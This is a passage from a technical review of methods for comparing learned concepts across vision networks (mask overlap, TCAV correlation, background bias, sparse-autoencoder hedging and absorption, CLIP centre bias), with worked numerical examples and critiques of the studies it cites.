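1. Run ICE on a set of training photographs, separately for each layer, to get the concept vectors.
2. Take *N* new photographs and compute the strength of each concept at every grid position.
3. Turn each grid into a concept mask with ICE's 0-to-1 rescaling, enlarging it to a fixed image size by blending neighbouring values before applying the threshold.
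4. For concept *i* of one layer and concept *j* of the other, compute the IoU of the two masks on each photograph and average the results.

They call the average unsupervised concept similarity (UCS):

$$\mathrm{UCS}_{i,j} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathrm{IoU}(M_i^k, M_j^k)$$

Here *M<sub>i</sub><sup>k</sup>* is the mask of concept *i* on photograph *k*. Suppose two networks each have a concept that looks like "wheel". On one small photograph, the first network's mask covers 40 pixels, the second's covers 50, and they share 30. The IoU is then 30/60 = 0.5, even though three quarters of the smaller mask lies inside the larger one.

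Scoring every concept of one layer against every concept of the other produces a grid. If each row and each column has one high value and the rest are low, the concepts match one to one. The procedure only needs masks, so any discovery method that locates its concepts would work, not just ICE.

A mask records where a concept is active but not what it responds to there. Suppose one network has a concept for "yellow" and another has one for "car body". If yellow taxis are the only yellow things and the only cars in the test photographs, the two masks will nearly coincide and the UCS will be high. Adding photographs of lemons and black cars would lower the score, because each would activate only one of the concepts. High scores on uniform images therefore call for caution, since different concepts can look the same on them.

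### Photographs that do not contain the concept

Averaging over all *N* photographs causes trouble when many of them lack the object. Suppose two "wheel" concepts have an IoU of 0.8 on each of the 40 test photographs that contain wheels and 0.1 on each of the other 60. Their UCS is

$$\frac{40 \times 0.8 + 60 \times 0.1}{100} = 0.38$$

The same pair would score 0.8 on a test set in which every photograph showed wheels, even though the networks agree about wheels to the same extent in both cases.

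How low the score falls depends on the rescaling. Mikriukov and colleagues say they rescale each 1 × *H* × *W* map, the grid for one concept in one photograph, but they give no formula and no special rule for absent concepts. On the most natural reading, the strongest position in every photograph gets the value 1 whether or not the concept is there. In a photograph of a street without wheels, the "wheel" mask then marks whatever produced the strongest response, perhaps a manhole cover in one network and a round sign in the other. Both networks may have responded very weakly, which would be agreement that no wheel was present, but the rescaling hides this.

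One could instead use a single scale for the whole test set. In the 60 photographs without wheels, weak responses would then stay below the threshold, so both masks would be empty and the IoU would be 0/0. The score for the pair in the example would depend on how one chose to treat these photographs. It would be 0.32 if they count as 0, 0.92 if they count as 1, and 0.8 if they are left out.

Bau and colleagues compared channels with human outlines, not with each other. They set one threshold per channel for the whole dataset, at the level that only 0.5% of positions exceed, and added up the shared areas and the combined areas over all images before dividing. Suppose the two "wheel" masks together cover 1,000 pixels and share 800 in each of the 40 photographs with wheels, and together cover 100 and share 10 in each of the 60 others. The average IoU is again 0.38, but the pooled IoU is 32,600/46,000,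 or about 0.71. Photographs with large masks dominate the pooled score, so a pair's masks could differ on every small, distant wheel and the pair would still score well.

The choice affects faces and everyday scenes differently. Nearly every celebrity portrait contains hair, a face and a neck, but a COCO photograph of a person may cut off the legs or hide them behind a table. The UCS for "legs" could therefore be lower than that for "hair", even if two networks located legs equally well whenever legs were visible.

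### Faces and everyday scenes

Mikriukov and colleagues compared three object detectors. YOLOv5s and SSD predict all their boxes in a single pass, while Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies them. They also use different convolutional networks (DarkNet, VGG and MobileNetV3).

The researchers used ICE to extract five concepts per layer from the 100 CelebA faces and ten per layer from the 300 everyday scenes. The scenes came from a pool of 1,685 COCO images containing 2,679 people who appeared large enough in the image. The researchers computed the UCS on another 100 photographs from each collection, with a mask threshold of 0.25. They also inspected the masks and score grids of different layers by eye to find the layers where the networks' concepts agreed best.

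On the faces, the five concepts in the chosen layer of each network had the same names in all three networks: "hair", "upper face", "lower face", "neck" and "background". The table gives the UCS of each matched pair as a percentage. For YOLOv5s and SSD, it includes the scores at two higher thresholds.

| Concept | YOLOv5s and SSD, threshold 0.25 | Same pair, 0.5 | Same pair, 0.75 | YOLOv5s and Faster R-CNN, 0.25 | SSD and Faster R-CNN, 0.25 |
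|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 60.9 | 30.7 | 6.4 | 81.8 | 62.7 |
| Upper face | 68.7 | 61.7 | 40.3 | 64.8 | 53.3 |
| Lower face | 65.6 | 58.8 | 33.2 | 49.1 | 38.9 |
| Neck | 50.7 | 31.7 | 7.9 | 73.2 | 48.1 |
| Hair | 49.4 | 42.4 | 20.5 | 52.4 | 48.3 |

For YOLOv5s and SSD at the lowest threshold, no mismatched pair scored above 26.2, so the one-to-one match is clear. The match between SSD and Faster R-CNN is much less clear. SSD's "lower face" scored 38.9 with Faster R-CNN's "lower face" and 38.5 with its "upper face". Faster R-CNN's "lower face" overlapped more with SSD's "neck", at 40.8, than with SSD's "lower face". This match depends partly on the names people gave the concepts and on the requirement that each concept be matched to only one other.

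On COCO, some concepts had no recognisable meaning and some had no counterpart in the other networks. Mikriukov and colleagues inspected the highest-scoring pairs and still found concepts that all three networks shared, such as "legs", "head" and "background". They do not report how many of the ten concepts per layer they could name, and their COCO grids show scores as colours without numbers, so readers can tell the direction of the difference between the collections but not its size.

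Mikriukov and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the scenes, where each photograph may contain a different set of concepts. In their results, they write that high variability "may lead to a lower quality" of extracted concepts, but under limitations they write that diversity "strongly affects" quality. In their workshop slides, they say only that the diversity of the test data affects how complex the further inspection is. The more cautious statements fit the evidence better because several other things changed along with the diversity.

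One is the number of concepts. ICE had to divide the COCO activations into twice as many concepts, and some may be impossible to name because the division was too fine for these photographs. Mikriukov and colleagues list the number of concepts and the complexity of the images as main influences on whether they can find matching layers.

The COCO comparison also used later layers of YOLOv5s and SSD than the face comparison did, and a poor choice of layer can by itself produce poor matches. In a pair of poorly chosen layers with five concepts each, a YOLOv5s concept scored 46.9 with one Faster R-CNN concept and 47.9 with another. In another such pair, one SSD concept scored at most 5.7 with any YOLOv5s concept. These failures look much like the ones on COCO, even though they occurred with five concepts, the number used for faces.

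Then there is the framing of the faces. CelebA's portraits are aligned, so eyes, mouth and hair fall in almost the same place every time. A concept that simply responded to the top of the picture would overlap well with "hair". Some overlap also arises by chance. If two masks cover fractions *p* and *q* of an image and their positions are unrelated, they share about *pq* of it, so their expected IoU is roughly

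$$\frac{pq}{p + q - pq}$$

Two independent masks that each cover half the image have an expected intersection over union (IoU) of about 0.33. For two that each cover a tenth, it is only 0.05. "Background" masks are usually large, so a score of 60.9 for "background" is less impressive than the same score would be for "neck". Mikriukov and colleagues report no chance baseline. The low scores between mismatched concepts rule out pure chance, but the portraits' framing could still explain the high scores, since hair and necks occupy different parts of every portrait. A simple control would compare one network's "hair" mask on one portrait with the other network's "hair" mask on a different portrait. If the score stayed high, it would come from the framing.

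The researchers also judged for themselves whether each concept was interpretable, knowing which collection each mask came from. They did not ask independent viewers to name the concepts. All three networks were detectors, so the result may not carry over to image classifiers. A classifier does not have to locate each person, so it can reach the right label using any mixture of object and surroundings that predicts it.

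Mikriukov and colleagues recommend using uniform image collections for a full comparison of two networks. This makes sense for their purpose of helping engineers choose between models. But uniform collections can't test whether concepts still apply in cluttered scenes, because they leave out these difficult scenes. They also leave out the lemons and black cars that could show that two overlapping concepts are different.

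### The effect of thresholds and grid sizes

The scores depend heavily on the threshold used to turn strengths into masks. Across the five face concepts, the average score for matched pairs from YOLOv5s and SSD falls from 59.1 at a threshold of 0.25 to 45.1 at 0.5 and 21.7 at 0.75. A higher threshold leaves only the peaks of each concept, and concepts from two networks can cover the same region but peak in different places.

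The order of the concepts also changes, with "background" scoring higher than "hair" at a threshold of 0.25 and lower at 0.5. Scores between mismatched concepts fall even faster, from at most 26.2 to at most 2.6, so the matches remain easy to pick out. A UCS of 40 may be a strong match at one threshold and a weak one at another, so it makes little sense to compare scores from studies with different thresholds.

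Mikriukov and colleagues measure a concept's robustness by how little it loses as the threshold rises. "Upper face" and "lower face" are the most robust of the five concepts by this measure. "Background" almost disappears, possibly because it has no natural peak.

Differences in grid size also distort the scores. Suppose that, for an image 224 pixels wide, one network has a 7 × 7 grid with cells 32 pixels wide and another has a 14 × 14 grid with cells 16 pixels wide. If a small dog activates a single cell in each, and one cell lies inside the other, the masks cover 1,024 and 256 pixels before any smoothing. Their IoU is only 0.25, although both networks detect the dog. For a face that fills the image, the same difference in grid size affects only the edges of the mask. Coarse grids therefore lower the scores of small objects most, and small objects are more common in cluttered scenes. Mikriukov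 and colleagues excluded people who appeared small, which limits the effect in their COCO results, but parts such as heads are still much smaller than the people they belong to.

They suggest that choosing a separate enlargement for each pair of layers might help, though the scores would then be harder to compare across pairs. The problem also arises with other measures, and *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* (2021) describes low resolution in later layers as a reason for poor overlap with labelled eyes, mouths and noses. The masks also depend on the order of the steps. Mikriukov and colleagues enlarge the grid before applying the threshold, which gives smooth outlines, while *Net2Vec* (2018) applies the threshold first, so each mask starts out as a set of whole cells.

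### Starting from named concepts

Mikriukov and colleagues have a second measure for cases where a person chooses the concepts in advance. For each named concept, they train a TCAV vector in each of the two layers, using the version with one entry per channel. They then take a set of test photographs and, within each layer, compute the cosine similarity between the concept vector and each photograph's averaged activations. The comparison between layers is the correlation between these two lists of similarities:

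$$\mathrm{SFSS}_{a,b} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathrm{corr}\left(\{\cos(v_a^i, x_{a,k})\}_{k=1}^{N},\ \{\cos(v_b^i, x_{b,k})\}_{k=1}^{N}\right)$$

Here *v<sub>a</sub><sup>i</sup>* is the vector for concept *i* in layer *a*, *x<sub>a,k</sub>* is the averaged activation of photograph *k* in that layer, and *M* is the number of concepts. They call it supervised feature space similarity (SFSS). Suppose four photographs have cosines of 0.92, 0.32, 0.88 and 0.24 with "head" in one layer and 0.89, 0.36, 0.74 and 0.31 in the other. The correlation is about 0.99, because the same two photographs have high cosines with "head" in both layers. The measure never directly compares vectors from different layers, so the layers can have different numbers of channels. It also needs no mask or threshold, but it does not show where in the photograph the concept was.

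The researchers made their own concept examples by using ICE on YOLOv5s to cut out 100 image pieces each for "legs", "head" and "torso", then pasting one to five of them at random onto a noise background. For faces, they used pieces of hair, upper face, lower face and neck, with one piece per example. They tested on 200 random COCO images.

Layers at the same relative depth were the most similar, whatever the total number of layers. The face concepts gave higher similarity between networks than the body parts did, and across a wider range of layers. The test photographs came from COCO, so uniform test images cannot explain this difference. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest that parts of a face are simpler and less abstract than parts of a body. The concept examples may also have contributed, because a single piece of an aligned face varies less than several legs in different poses. All the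 pieces came from concepts found in YOLOv5s, so the other two networks were tested on its representations of parts such as the head.

### Later uses and other ways to compare

Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) used the mask comparison to study adversarial attacks on image classifiers. An adversarial attack slightly changes a photograph's pixels so that the network gives a wrong label, such as "taxi" for a fire engine. The researchers took 50 photographs from each of eight ImageNet classes. For each of five classifiers, they found concepts in the original and attacked photographs and scored how much the concepts' masks overlapped. They paired the concepts to maximize total similarity, then counted a concept as changed if its pair scored below a cut-off.

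The attack study reports results for cut-offs of 75, 50 and 25, which is more informative than using a single cut-off. The weakest attack tested changed the fewest concepts, as expected if the measure works. By the same cut-offs, most of the one-to-one matches on faces would look fragile. Only one of the fifteen matched pairs at the 0.25 mask threshold scored above 75, and five scored below 50. The attack study shows that the measure can be used on classifiers, but its photographs come from ImageNet, so it does not test whether classifiers' concepts get worse in multi-object scenes.

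Newer methods compare concepts without masks. In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025), Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona extract concepts with CRAFT and run both networks on the same image crops. They then train a linear model to predict the strength of one network's concept from all the activations of the other, and use the correlation between predicted and actual strengths as the score. This can detect a concept that the second network spreads over several directions, which a one-to-one comparison of masks would miss. A crop without the concept no longer lowers the score, as long as the predicted and actual strengths are both low.

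Kondapaneni and colleagues also test whether the differences change the classifier's labels, by replacing a concept's real strengths with the predicted ones and running the rest of the network. They warn against judging similarity from the strongest examples, because two concepts can have the same top images and be unrelated on all the others. The same caution applies to inspecting COCO concepts, where a few convincing masks can suggest a match that does not hold across the collection.

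Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (*Beyond Scalars*, 2025) compare vision transformers by grouping each network's activation vectors into clusters, with each vector belonging to several clusters to different degrees. They then check whether pairs of vectors belong together to a similar degree in both networks. Their measure extends the Rand index, a standard score for comparing two ways of sorting the same items, and like the correlation, it needs no mask threshold.

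*SPARC* (2025) instead trains sparse autoencoders so that several networks share one set of latents. Each latent stands for the same candidate concept in every network, so there is no need to match concepts afterwards. But the training encourages this agreement, so finding "legs" in all the networks is weaker evidence than finding it in three networks analysed separately.

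## Why varied scenes produce mixed concepts

The three detectors' concepts were harder to name on COCO than on celebrity faces, but the two tests differed in too many ways to show why. Arithmetic can isolate some possible causes. For example, a method with too few concepts for what the photographs contain must lose or blend something, whichever network it is applied to. Finding out how often this happens in trained classifiers takes experiments, and the existing evidence is uneven. The experiments on backgrounds and appearances use concepts that people specified in advance, and the most detailed work on how sparse autoencoders blend features uses language models rather than image classifiers.

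### Too few concepts to go round

Suppose some street photographs supply 100 patches: 50 of road, 30 of sky, 15 of taxi and 5 of dog. Every activation vector has length 1, and vectors for different kinds of patch are perpendicular, so the four kinds are very easy to tell apart. With no concepts at all, the squared reconstruction error is 100. A concept vector that matches one kind removes the error for every patch of that kind, so with two concepts NMF does best by choosing road and sky. The share of the error that remains is

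$$\frac{15 + 5}{100} = 20\%$$

The concepts omit the taxi and the dog, even if "taxi" is the label the researcher wants to explain. A third concept would recover the taxi and cut the error to 5%, but the dog would still be missing. Reconstruction error can therefore be low even when the concepts omit a rare object completely.

NMF's two concepts are at least pure. K-means, however, has to put every patch in a cluster, and its best two clusters here are road alone and everything else together. The centre of the second is 60% sky, 30% taxi and 10% dog.

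NMF can also produce blends when two kinds are equally common. Suppose there are 10 taxi patches and 10 dog patches, and NMF may use three concepts. Road and sky take two of them. If the third vector lies between taxi and dog, at an angle θ from taxi, the remaining error is

$$10\sin^2\theta + 10\cos^2\theta = 10$$

A pure taxi concept, a pure dog concept and every blend of the two fit equally well, so the solver's starting point may determine which one the researcher sees.

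Aligned faces largely avoid this shortage because every portrait shows the same few parts. More portraits add little that is new, whereas more everyday scenes keep adding new things. The shortage therefore depends more on semantic diversity than on the number of objects in each image.

Concepts also blend because real activations overlap. Suppose 40 patches show road, and 10 of them also show a shadow that appears nowhere else. Plain road is (1, 0) and shaded road is (1, 1). With only one concept, a pure "road" vector leaves an error of 10, while a vector with 0.3 parts shadow to one part road leaves an error of about 7. The best single concept for road therefore includes a little shadow.

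In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show that sparse autoencoders also mix features when they have fewer latents than there are features. They call this feature hedging. In their simulations, a stronger sparsity penalty did not help when one of two features occurred only alongside the other, because mixing them never made the latent active more often. When two features rarely occurred together, the latent for one included a negative amount of the other, so a "snow" latent might include "grass" with a negative weight.

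### Things that always appear together

Suppose every photograph of a surfboard also shows a person, and each photograph gives one summed vector, (1, 1), with the first entry for the person and the second for the board. A single blended concept, (1, 1), reconstructs the whole collection perfectly, and so do two separate concepts, (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with a weight of 1. Reconstruction error is zero in both cases, however many photographs there are, so it can't be used to choose between them. A sparsity penalty favours the blended concept. If concept vectors have length 1, the blended concept needs a weight of √2, or about 1.41, while the separate concepts need weights that add up to 2.

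Adding photographs of people without surfboards removes only part of the ambiguity. Two concepts are now needed, but the pair "person" and "surfboard" and the pair "person" and "person with surfboard" both fit perfectly. Adding photographs of surfboards without people removes the remaining ambiguity for NMF, provided there are two concepts and no reconstruction error. Non-negative vectors can add up to (0, 1) only if none of them contains any "person", so one concept must be purely "surfboard". By the same reasoning for (1, 0), the other must be purely "person".

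Variety can therefore make concepts more mixed or less mixed. More varied scenes give a fixed number of concepts more content to cover, but they also include the exceptions needed to separate things that usually occur together. Concepts from a uniform collection may be easy to name only because no image in the collection shows that they are blends.

Patch-level vectors can supply these exceptions within a single photograph. Some patches show only the surfer's back and others only the board, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) both occur even if the two objects never appear in separate pictures. This works only if enough patches cover one object each. It fails for a small object that always shares its patch with something else, such as a dog's lead in a hand, and for properties that occupy the same pixels, such as a taxi's colour and its bodywork. In deep layers, a patch's vector also contains information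 from its surroundings.

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, give more general conditions. They assume that an image's activation vector *e* is a linear mixture of the amounts *z* of the true concepts in it:

$$e = Dz$$

The matrix *D* is invertible, so there are as many concepts as entries in *e*. A method identifies the concepts if it is guaranteed to recover them, apart from their order and scale. PCA identifies them only if they are uncorrelated, have different variances and lie in perpendicular directions. Requiring different variances rules out ties like the one between taxi and dog. Independent component analysis (ICA), which searches for statistically independent directions, works for directions at any angle, but it requires the concepts to be fully independent and at most one of them to be Gaussian.

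Ordinary photographs break these conditions. Leemann and colleagues describe a ResNet50 that labelled a traffic light at night as a jack-o'-lantern. Most of the jack-o'-lantern photographs had dark backgrounds, and "darkness" contributed to the mistake. If a discovery method had merged darkness with the pumpkin's shape, its explanation could not have shown which of the two was responsible. PCA and ICA may still succeed on some correlated collections, but the theorems no longer guarantee it.

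Leemann and colleagues also prove that correlated concepts can be recovered using the pixels they affect. In the stricter version of their method, a small change to one concept must alter different pixels from a small change to any other. A surfer and a board roughly satisfy this, but darkness and a pumpkin do not, because darkness changes the pumpkin's pixels too. A looser version allows the pixels to overlap if the effects are mathematically independent. In experiments that included correlated concepts, the new methods matched the true concepts up to 29% better than competing methods. Both versions assume that the network encodes the concepts linearly and is unaffected by changes unrelated to them.

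### Backgrounds that leak into the concept

The tilt of the "wheel" vector towards asphalt is an example of background bias. In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) tested for this bias in Net2Vec-style concept vectors. Each vector comes from a linear classifier that learns, from images in which the concept is outlined, to decide whether the concept is present at each grid position. The researchers trained vectors for 20 Pascal VOC concepts and 50 ImageNet classes in five image classifiers and two object detectors.

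They then cut the objects out of test photographs and pasted them onto scenes from ten groups, including fields, roads and engine rooms. For each group, they measured the IoU between the predicted mask and the object's outline, and compared it with the IoU for the same objects on randomly chosen backgrounds. The table gives the relative change for some of the Pascal VOC concepts and the average for all 20. The last column gives the change for the objects on their original backgrounds.

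| Concept | Road | Engine room | Field | Original background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | −10.9% | −37.9% | +18.0% | +11.5% |
| Car | −6.8% | −27.5% | +10.9% | −6.2% |
| Chair | −6.6% | −34.3% | +13.9% | −17.0% |
| Train | −4.9% | −32.5% | +14.8% | +12.2% |
| Person | −2.3% | −6.9% | +1.1% | −6.3% |
| Horse | −0.1% | −15.1% | +8.0% | +7.9% |
| Cow | +0.2% | −17.9% | +8.8% | +14.7% |
| Cat | +2.1% | −0.3% | −1.9% | +10.6% |
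| Average of all 20 | −2.4% | −18.3% | +7.1% | +4.0% |

A 2.4% loss would lower a concept's IoU from 0.45, which was the average in late layers, to 0.44. The loss for boats on roads would lower it to 0.40, and the loss for boats in engine rooms to 0.28.

Schwalbe and colleagues describe the results on roads as alarming because a car's vision system might miss an animal there, but their numbers for large animals are less dramatic. Elephants lost 2.2% on roads, black bears 1.5% and horses 0.1%, while cows, sheep and wild boar gained slightly. Street signs lost 9.7%, although they usually stand beside roads.

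They also suggest that the vectors for some animals and furniture use fields as evidence for the object, since these concepts did better in fields. But boats and trains gained more from fields than horses and cows did, so fields may simply be easy backgrounds. The indoor scenes are better evidence of a learned association, because cats, sofas, potted plants and television monitors gained between 2% and 8.4% indoors, while cars, cows and trains lost between 18% and 23%.

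The engine-room images come closest to a direct test of clutter, because only the object's surroundings change. Accuracy fell for nearly every concept in these images, which suggests that dense texture was a problem regardless of what the vectors had encoded about typical settings. However, this group contained only one kind of scene, and pasting an object into a picture can leave unnatural edges.

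Some losses may also come from labelling errors. The researchers used a classifier to reject backgrounds that seemed to contain the concept already, but it probably missed some. Potted plants lost 16.5% in gardens, where the vector may have responded to real plants that the outline left out.

Training the vectors on randomised backgrounds changed their directions considerably and improved their results on new backgrounds, with little or no loss on the original photographs. At least part of the bias therefore came from the example photographs. Any weakness that remains after such training may lie in the network. Concept discovery cannot use this remedy directly, because cutting out an object requires an outline and discovery starts without one.

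### One name, several appearances

The word "car" covers both a bonnet that fills the picture and a few pixels on the horizon. If a network encodes these appearances in different directions, no single vector can represent them all well. The average of three perpendicular vectors of equal length has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each. If 90% of the examples are near cars and the rest are distant, and the two directions are perpendicular, the average has a similarity of 0.99 with the near cars and 0.11 with the distant ones.

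Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, look for such differences by computing a separate vector for each concept in each photograph:

1. Take one photograph and a human outline of the concept in it.
2. Find the channel weights for which the weighted sum of the feature maps best reproduces that outline.
3. Repeat this for every photograph and every concept.
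4. Cluster the resulting vectors and inspect the photographs in each cluster.

They call each vector a local concept embedding. They computed 3,212 of these for 19 kinds of people, vehicles and animals in COCO, in each of six networks. In the two object detectors, the "car" vectors formed clusters for near, middle-distance and distant cars. In the four classifiers, they found only the near and middle-distance clusters, possibly because the classifiers had learned from ImageNet's larger objects and their late layers have coarse grids.

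Different concepts also overlapped. "Truck" covered vans, pickups and lorries, and some of its vectors fell among those for cars and buses. Part of this overlap came from the labels, because annotators had marked some identical regions as both "car" and "truck". Three networks separated "person" and "horse" poorly, and Mikriukov and colleagues attribute this to how often the two appear together. "Boat" and "elephant" were also close in three networks, apparently because both appear near water.

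The overlap was greater on COCO than on the simpler Pascal VOC photographs. Purity, the share of vectors that belong to the most common concept in their cluster, was higher for Pascal VOC in 16 of the 17 layers compared. In the last layer of Swin, a vision transformer, purity was 0.72 for Pascal VOC and 0.61 for COCO.

This is consistent with complex scenes producing less distinct concepts, but the comparison also favours Pascal VOC in two other ways. The clustering divided its vectors into about 24 to 28 clusters, compared with 17 to 21 for COCO, and smaller clusters tend to be purer. Its concepts also included household objects such as bottles and sofas, which made them easier to tell apart than a set of only people, vehicles and animals.

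The clusters also need careful interpretation because a local vector separates an object from the background of one particular photograph, so it partly describes that background. Vectors for people formed separate clusters for surfing, skiing, tennis and baseball. The network may represent these people differently, or the vectors may differ because separating a person from water takes different channels from separating one from snow. Repeating the analysis with the same people on randomised backgrounds would help distinguish these explanations.

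### Splitting, absorption and composition

A sparse autoencoder could give near and distant cars separate latents, which is called feature splitting. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a bird's "striped belly", which might be split between one latent for stripes and another for the belly. Neither latent would match the label well alone, although together they contain the information. Splitting can be harmless if people can recognise what each latent represents.

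Absorption is harder to notice. In the earlier collection, people appear both with and without surfboards, but surfboards always appear with people. A sparse autoencoder could represent a surfing photograph with separate "person" and "surfboard" latents, at a total strength of 2. It could also switch "person" off and use a single "person with surfboard" latent, at a strength of 1.41. Both reconstruct the vector perfectly, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty. The "person" latent then activates on every photograph of a person except those with surfboards. An analyst who looked only at its strongest examples would see people in all of them and miss the exception.

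*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this first in a simulation with four features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When a specific feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the latent for the general feature switched off whenever the specific feature appeared. The paper also proves that absorption lowers the training loss in this situation.

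They then found the same pattern in language models. One latent responded to words beginning with "s" but not to "short". A separate "short" latent responded instead and carried the information about the first letter. When the researchers removed the first-letter component from the "short" latent, it no longer significantly affected the model's spelling of the word. Absorption occurred in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. Visual concepts often have the required structure (for example, every dalmatian is a dog), but these experiments do not show how common absorption is in image classifiers.

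In feature composition, things that occur together merge into one latent, as the person and surfboard did. Klotz and colleagues also use the term for a more useful case, where "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" share a "yellow" latent and other latents specify the part. A latent that matches several labels may therefore blend different things or represent something the labels have in common.

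### More photographs or a larger dictionary

More data of the same kind would not solve these problems. With 5,000 road patches, 3,000 of sky, 1,500 of taxi and 500 of dog, the best two concepts are still road and sky. Another million photographs of people with surfboards would not make it any easier to separate the person from the surfboard.

It helps to include photographs that break the pattern, such as one of a surfboard on a car roof. In the background experiments, training with one new background per object improved the vectors on unfamiliar backgrounds, but using up to 32 brought no further gain. Adding such photographs also makes the collection more diverse, so the number of concepts may need to grow too.

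A larger dictionary solves the simplest problem, since four concepts can represent four kinds of patch without error. In the hedging simulations, a sparse autoencoder with one latent per feature also separated features that were merely correlated. It could not separate features that always appeared together, because the data would contain no example of one without the other.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained autoencoders and continued the training. If an old latent contained part of a missing feature, a new latent should take over that part, and the old one should change along the new one's direction. They measured this change and subtracted the amount expected for random directions. Hedging fell sharply as the number of latents grew, but some remained even with 65,536.

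Absorption, by contrast, became more common with larger dictionaries and with fewer active latents in language-model tests by Chanin and colleagues. A larger dictionary can therefore separate features that a smaller one blends, but leave more gaps in its general concepts. For images, Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

The nested dictionaries of Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption, but the inner ones have too few latents, so they hedge more. Chanin and colleagues obtained cleaner latents by adjusting the weight of each level in training, although some hedging and absorption remained.

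## What is lost when a whole scene becomes one vector

A larger dictionary can only separate features that are present in the activation vectors. Many concept methods start from one vector per image, and if that vector does not encode a dog on the pavement, no dictionary can recover a "dog" concept from it. Most research on this problem concerns CLIP, because many of these methods use its image vectors.

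CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on captioned images, so that a photograph and its caption get vectors with high cosine similarity. The text vector for "dog" can then serve as a ready-made concept vector for images. In the common vision-transformer versions, the image vector comes from the class token, an extra vector that passes through the layers alongside the patch vectors. The class token gathers information from the patch vectors by attention, a weighted average whose weights the network computes separately for each image.

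### Similarity to the labels

In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) compared the vector of each COCO validation image with the text vectors for the objects labelled in it. The average similarity fell as the number of objects in the image rose. Beyond six to eight objects, the labels were about as similar to images of random noise as to the real images.

It is unclear how many COCO scenes this affects, because Kang and colleagues write only of "objects with labels", which could mean object categories or individual objects. The average COCO image is well below the threshold when counting categories, but right at it when counting individual objects.

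A lower similarity also doesn't have to mean that information is gone. Suppose a scene has *k* objects whose vectors are perpendicular and of length 1, and the image vector is their sum, rescaled to length 1. Its cosine similarity with each object is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

Each object's cosine similarity to the summed scene vector is 0.71 for two objects and 0.35 for eight, even though the sum contains every object in full. An absent object with a random direction in a space of 512 dimensions, the size of CLIP's smaller models, would typically score within about 0.04 of zero, so "dog" at 0.35 would still stand out clearly. CLIP's real vectors are less regular, so the margin is smaller. The useful comparison is with labels for absent objects on the same photograph, which noise images can't provide. Because the similarity falls as objects are added, a fixed cut-off will not work for both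 simple and crowded scenes.

In *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether CLIP can identify which of COCO's 80 categories a photograph contains. When CLIP ranked the photographs for each category, its mean average precision was 36.9%, compared with 78.5% for a convolutional network trained on COCO's labels. They had expected 65.8%, based on how often CLIP's top label was correct. They conclude that CLIP concentrates on the most iconic object and treats the rest as context.

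Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because the paper's formula for CLIP's predictions converts similarities into shares that add up to 1 across all labels. Two equally clear objects can get at most 0.5 each, and eight at most 0.125 each. A dog in a busy street would rank below a dog photographed alone, even if both image vectors contained "dog" equally clearly.

### Objects near the edge

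Objects do not contribute equally to the image vector. Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, illustrate this with two photographs of a dog and a table. They used SpLiCE, a method that rewrites an image vector *x* as a sum of a few word vectors:

$$\min_{w \ge 0} \lVert Cw - x \rVert_2^2 + 2\lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

The columns of *C* are the text vectors for a list of words, and *w* holds their weights. The penalty λ works as it does in a sparse autoencoder. With the dog at the centre, "table" had a weight of 0.121, "dog" 0.034 and "puppy" 0.018. With the dog at the edge, the eight words with the highest weights included "woodworking" and "dining" but not "dog" or "puppy".

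The decomposition can't establish that such concepts vanish completely from the vector, as Chew and colleagues say they do. If the word vectors are perpendicular and of length 1, the weight of each word is its similarity to the image minus λ, or zero if that is negative. Suppose a taxi contributes ten times as much as a dog to the vector of a street scene, so that the similarities are about 0.995 for "taxi" and 0.10 for "dog". With λ at 0.15, "dog" gets a weight of zero even though it is still part of the vector. A classifier trained to detect dogs near the edge of the scene would be a better test of whether the vector contains that information.

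Drawing a red circle around the dog brought "dog" back with a weight of 0.005 and "pets" with 0.026. This doesn't settle the question either, because the circle changes the photograph and therefore its vector.

Chew and colleagues found broader and stronger evidence for centre bias when they tested 17 models from the CLIP family on photographs of an object on, under or beside a table or chair. Each model had to choose among four captions, which named the object, the furniture, both, or something unrelated. Every model chose the correct caption, "both", less often when the object was under or beside the furniture than when it was on top, near the centre of the picture. Accuracy fell by 17.5 to 56 percentage points. For OpenAI's original CLIP, it fell from 94.2% to 76.7% in the larger version and from 62.9% to 31.9% in the smaller one.

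Size and setting varied in these photographs, so the researchers also pasted small pictures of a fixed size onto textured backgrounds, either in the central cell of a grid or in its outer ring. The models still did worse at the edge. Each image contained only one object, so the bias doesn't depend on clutter, but it matters more in crowded scenes because most of the objects can't be at the centre.

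Chew and colleagues trace the loss to the last step, when the class token gathers information from the patches. In their example, the class token attended mainly to a table in the middle of the image, while patch vectors still attended to a bottle and a socket further out.

CLIP's image encoder also favours larger objects, as Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) found in *CLIP Under the Microscope*. One of their test sets has about 85,000 rendered images, each with two to five simple objects. They link the bias to CLIP's training and to LAION, a large collection of captioned web images. Mila's *Why Vision-Language Models Are Shortsighted* attributes a similar preference for prominent objects to short training captions. Someone photographing a taxi would probably write "a yellow taxi" and leave out the small dog at the edge of the street scene, so training does little to make the encoder represent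 the dog.

### Why a sum cannot say which object is yellow

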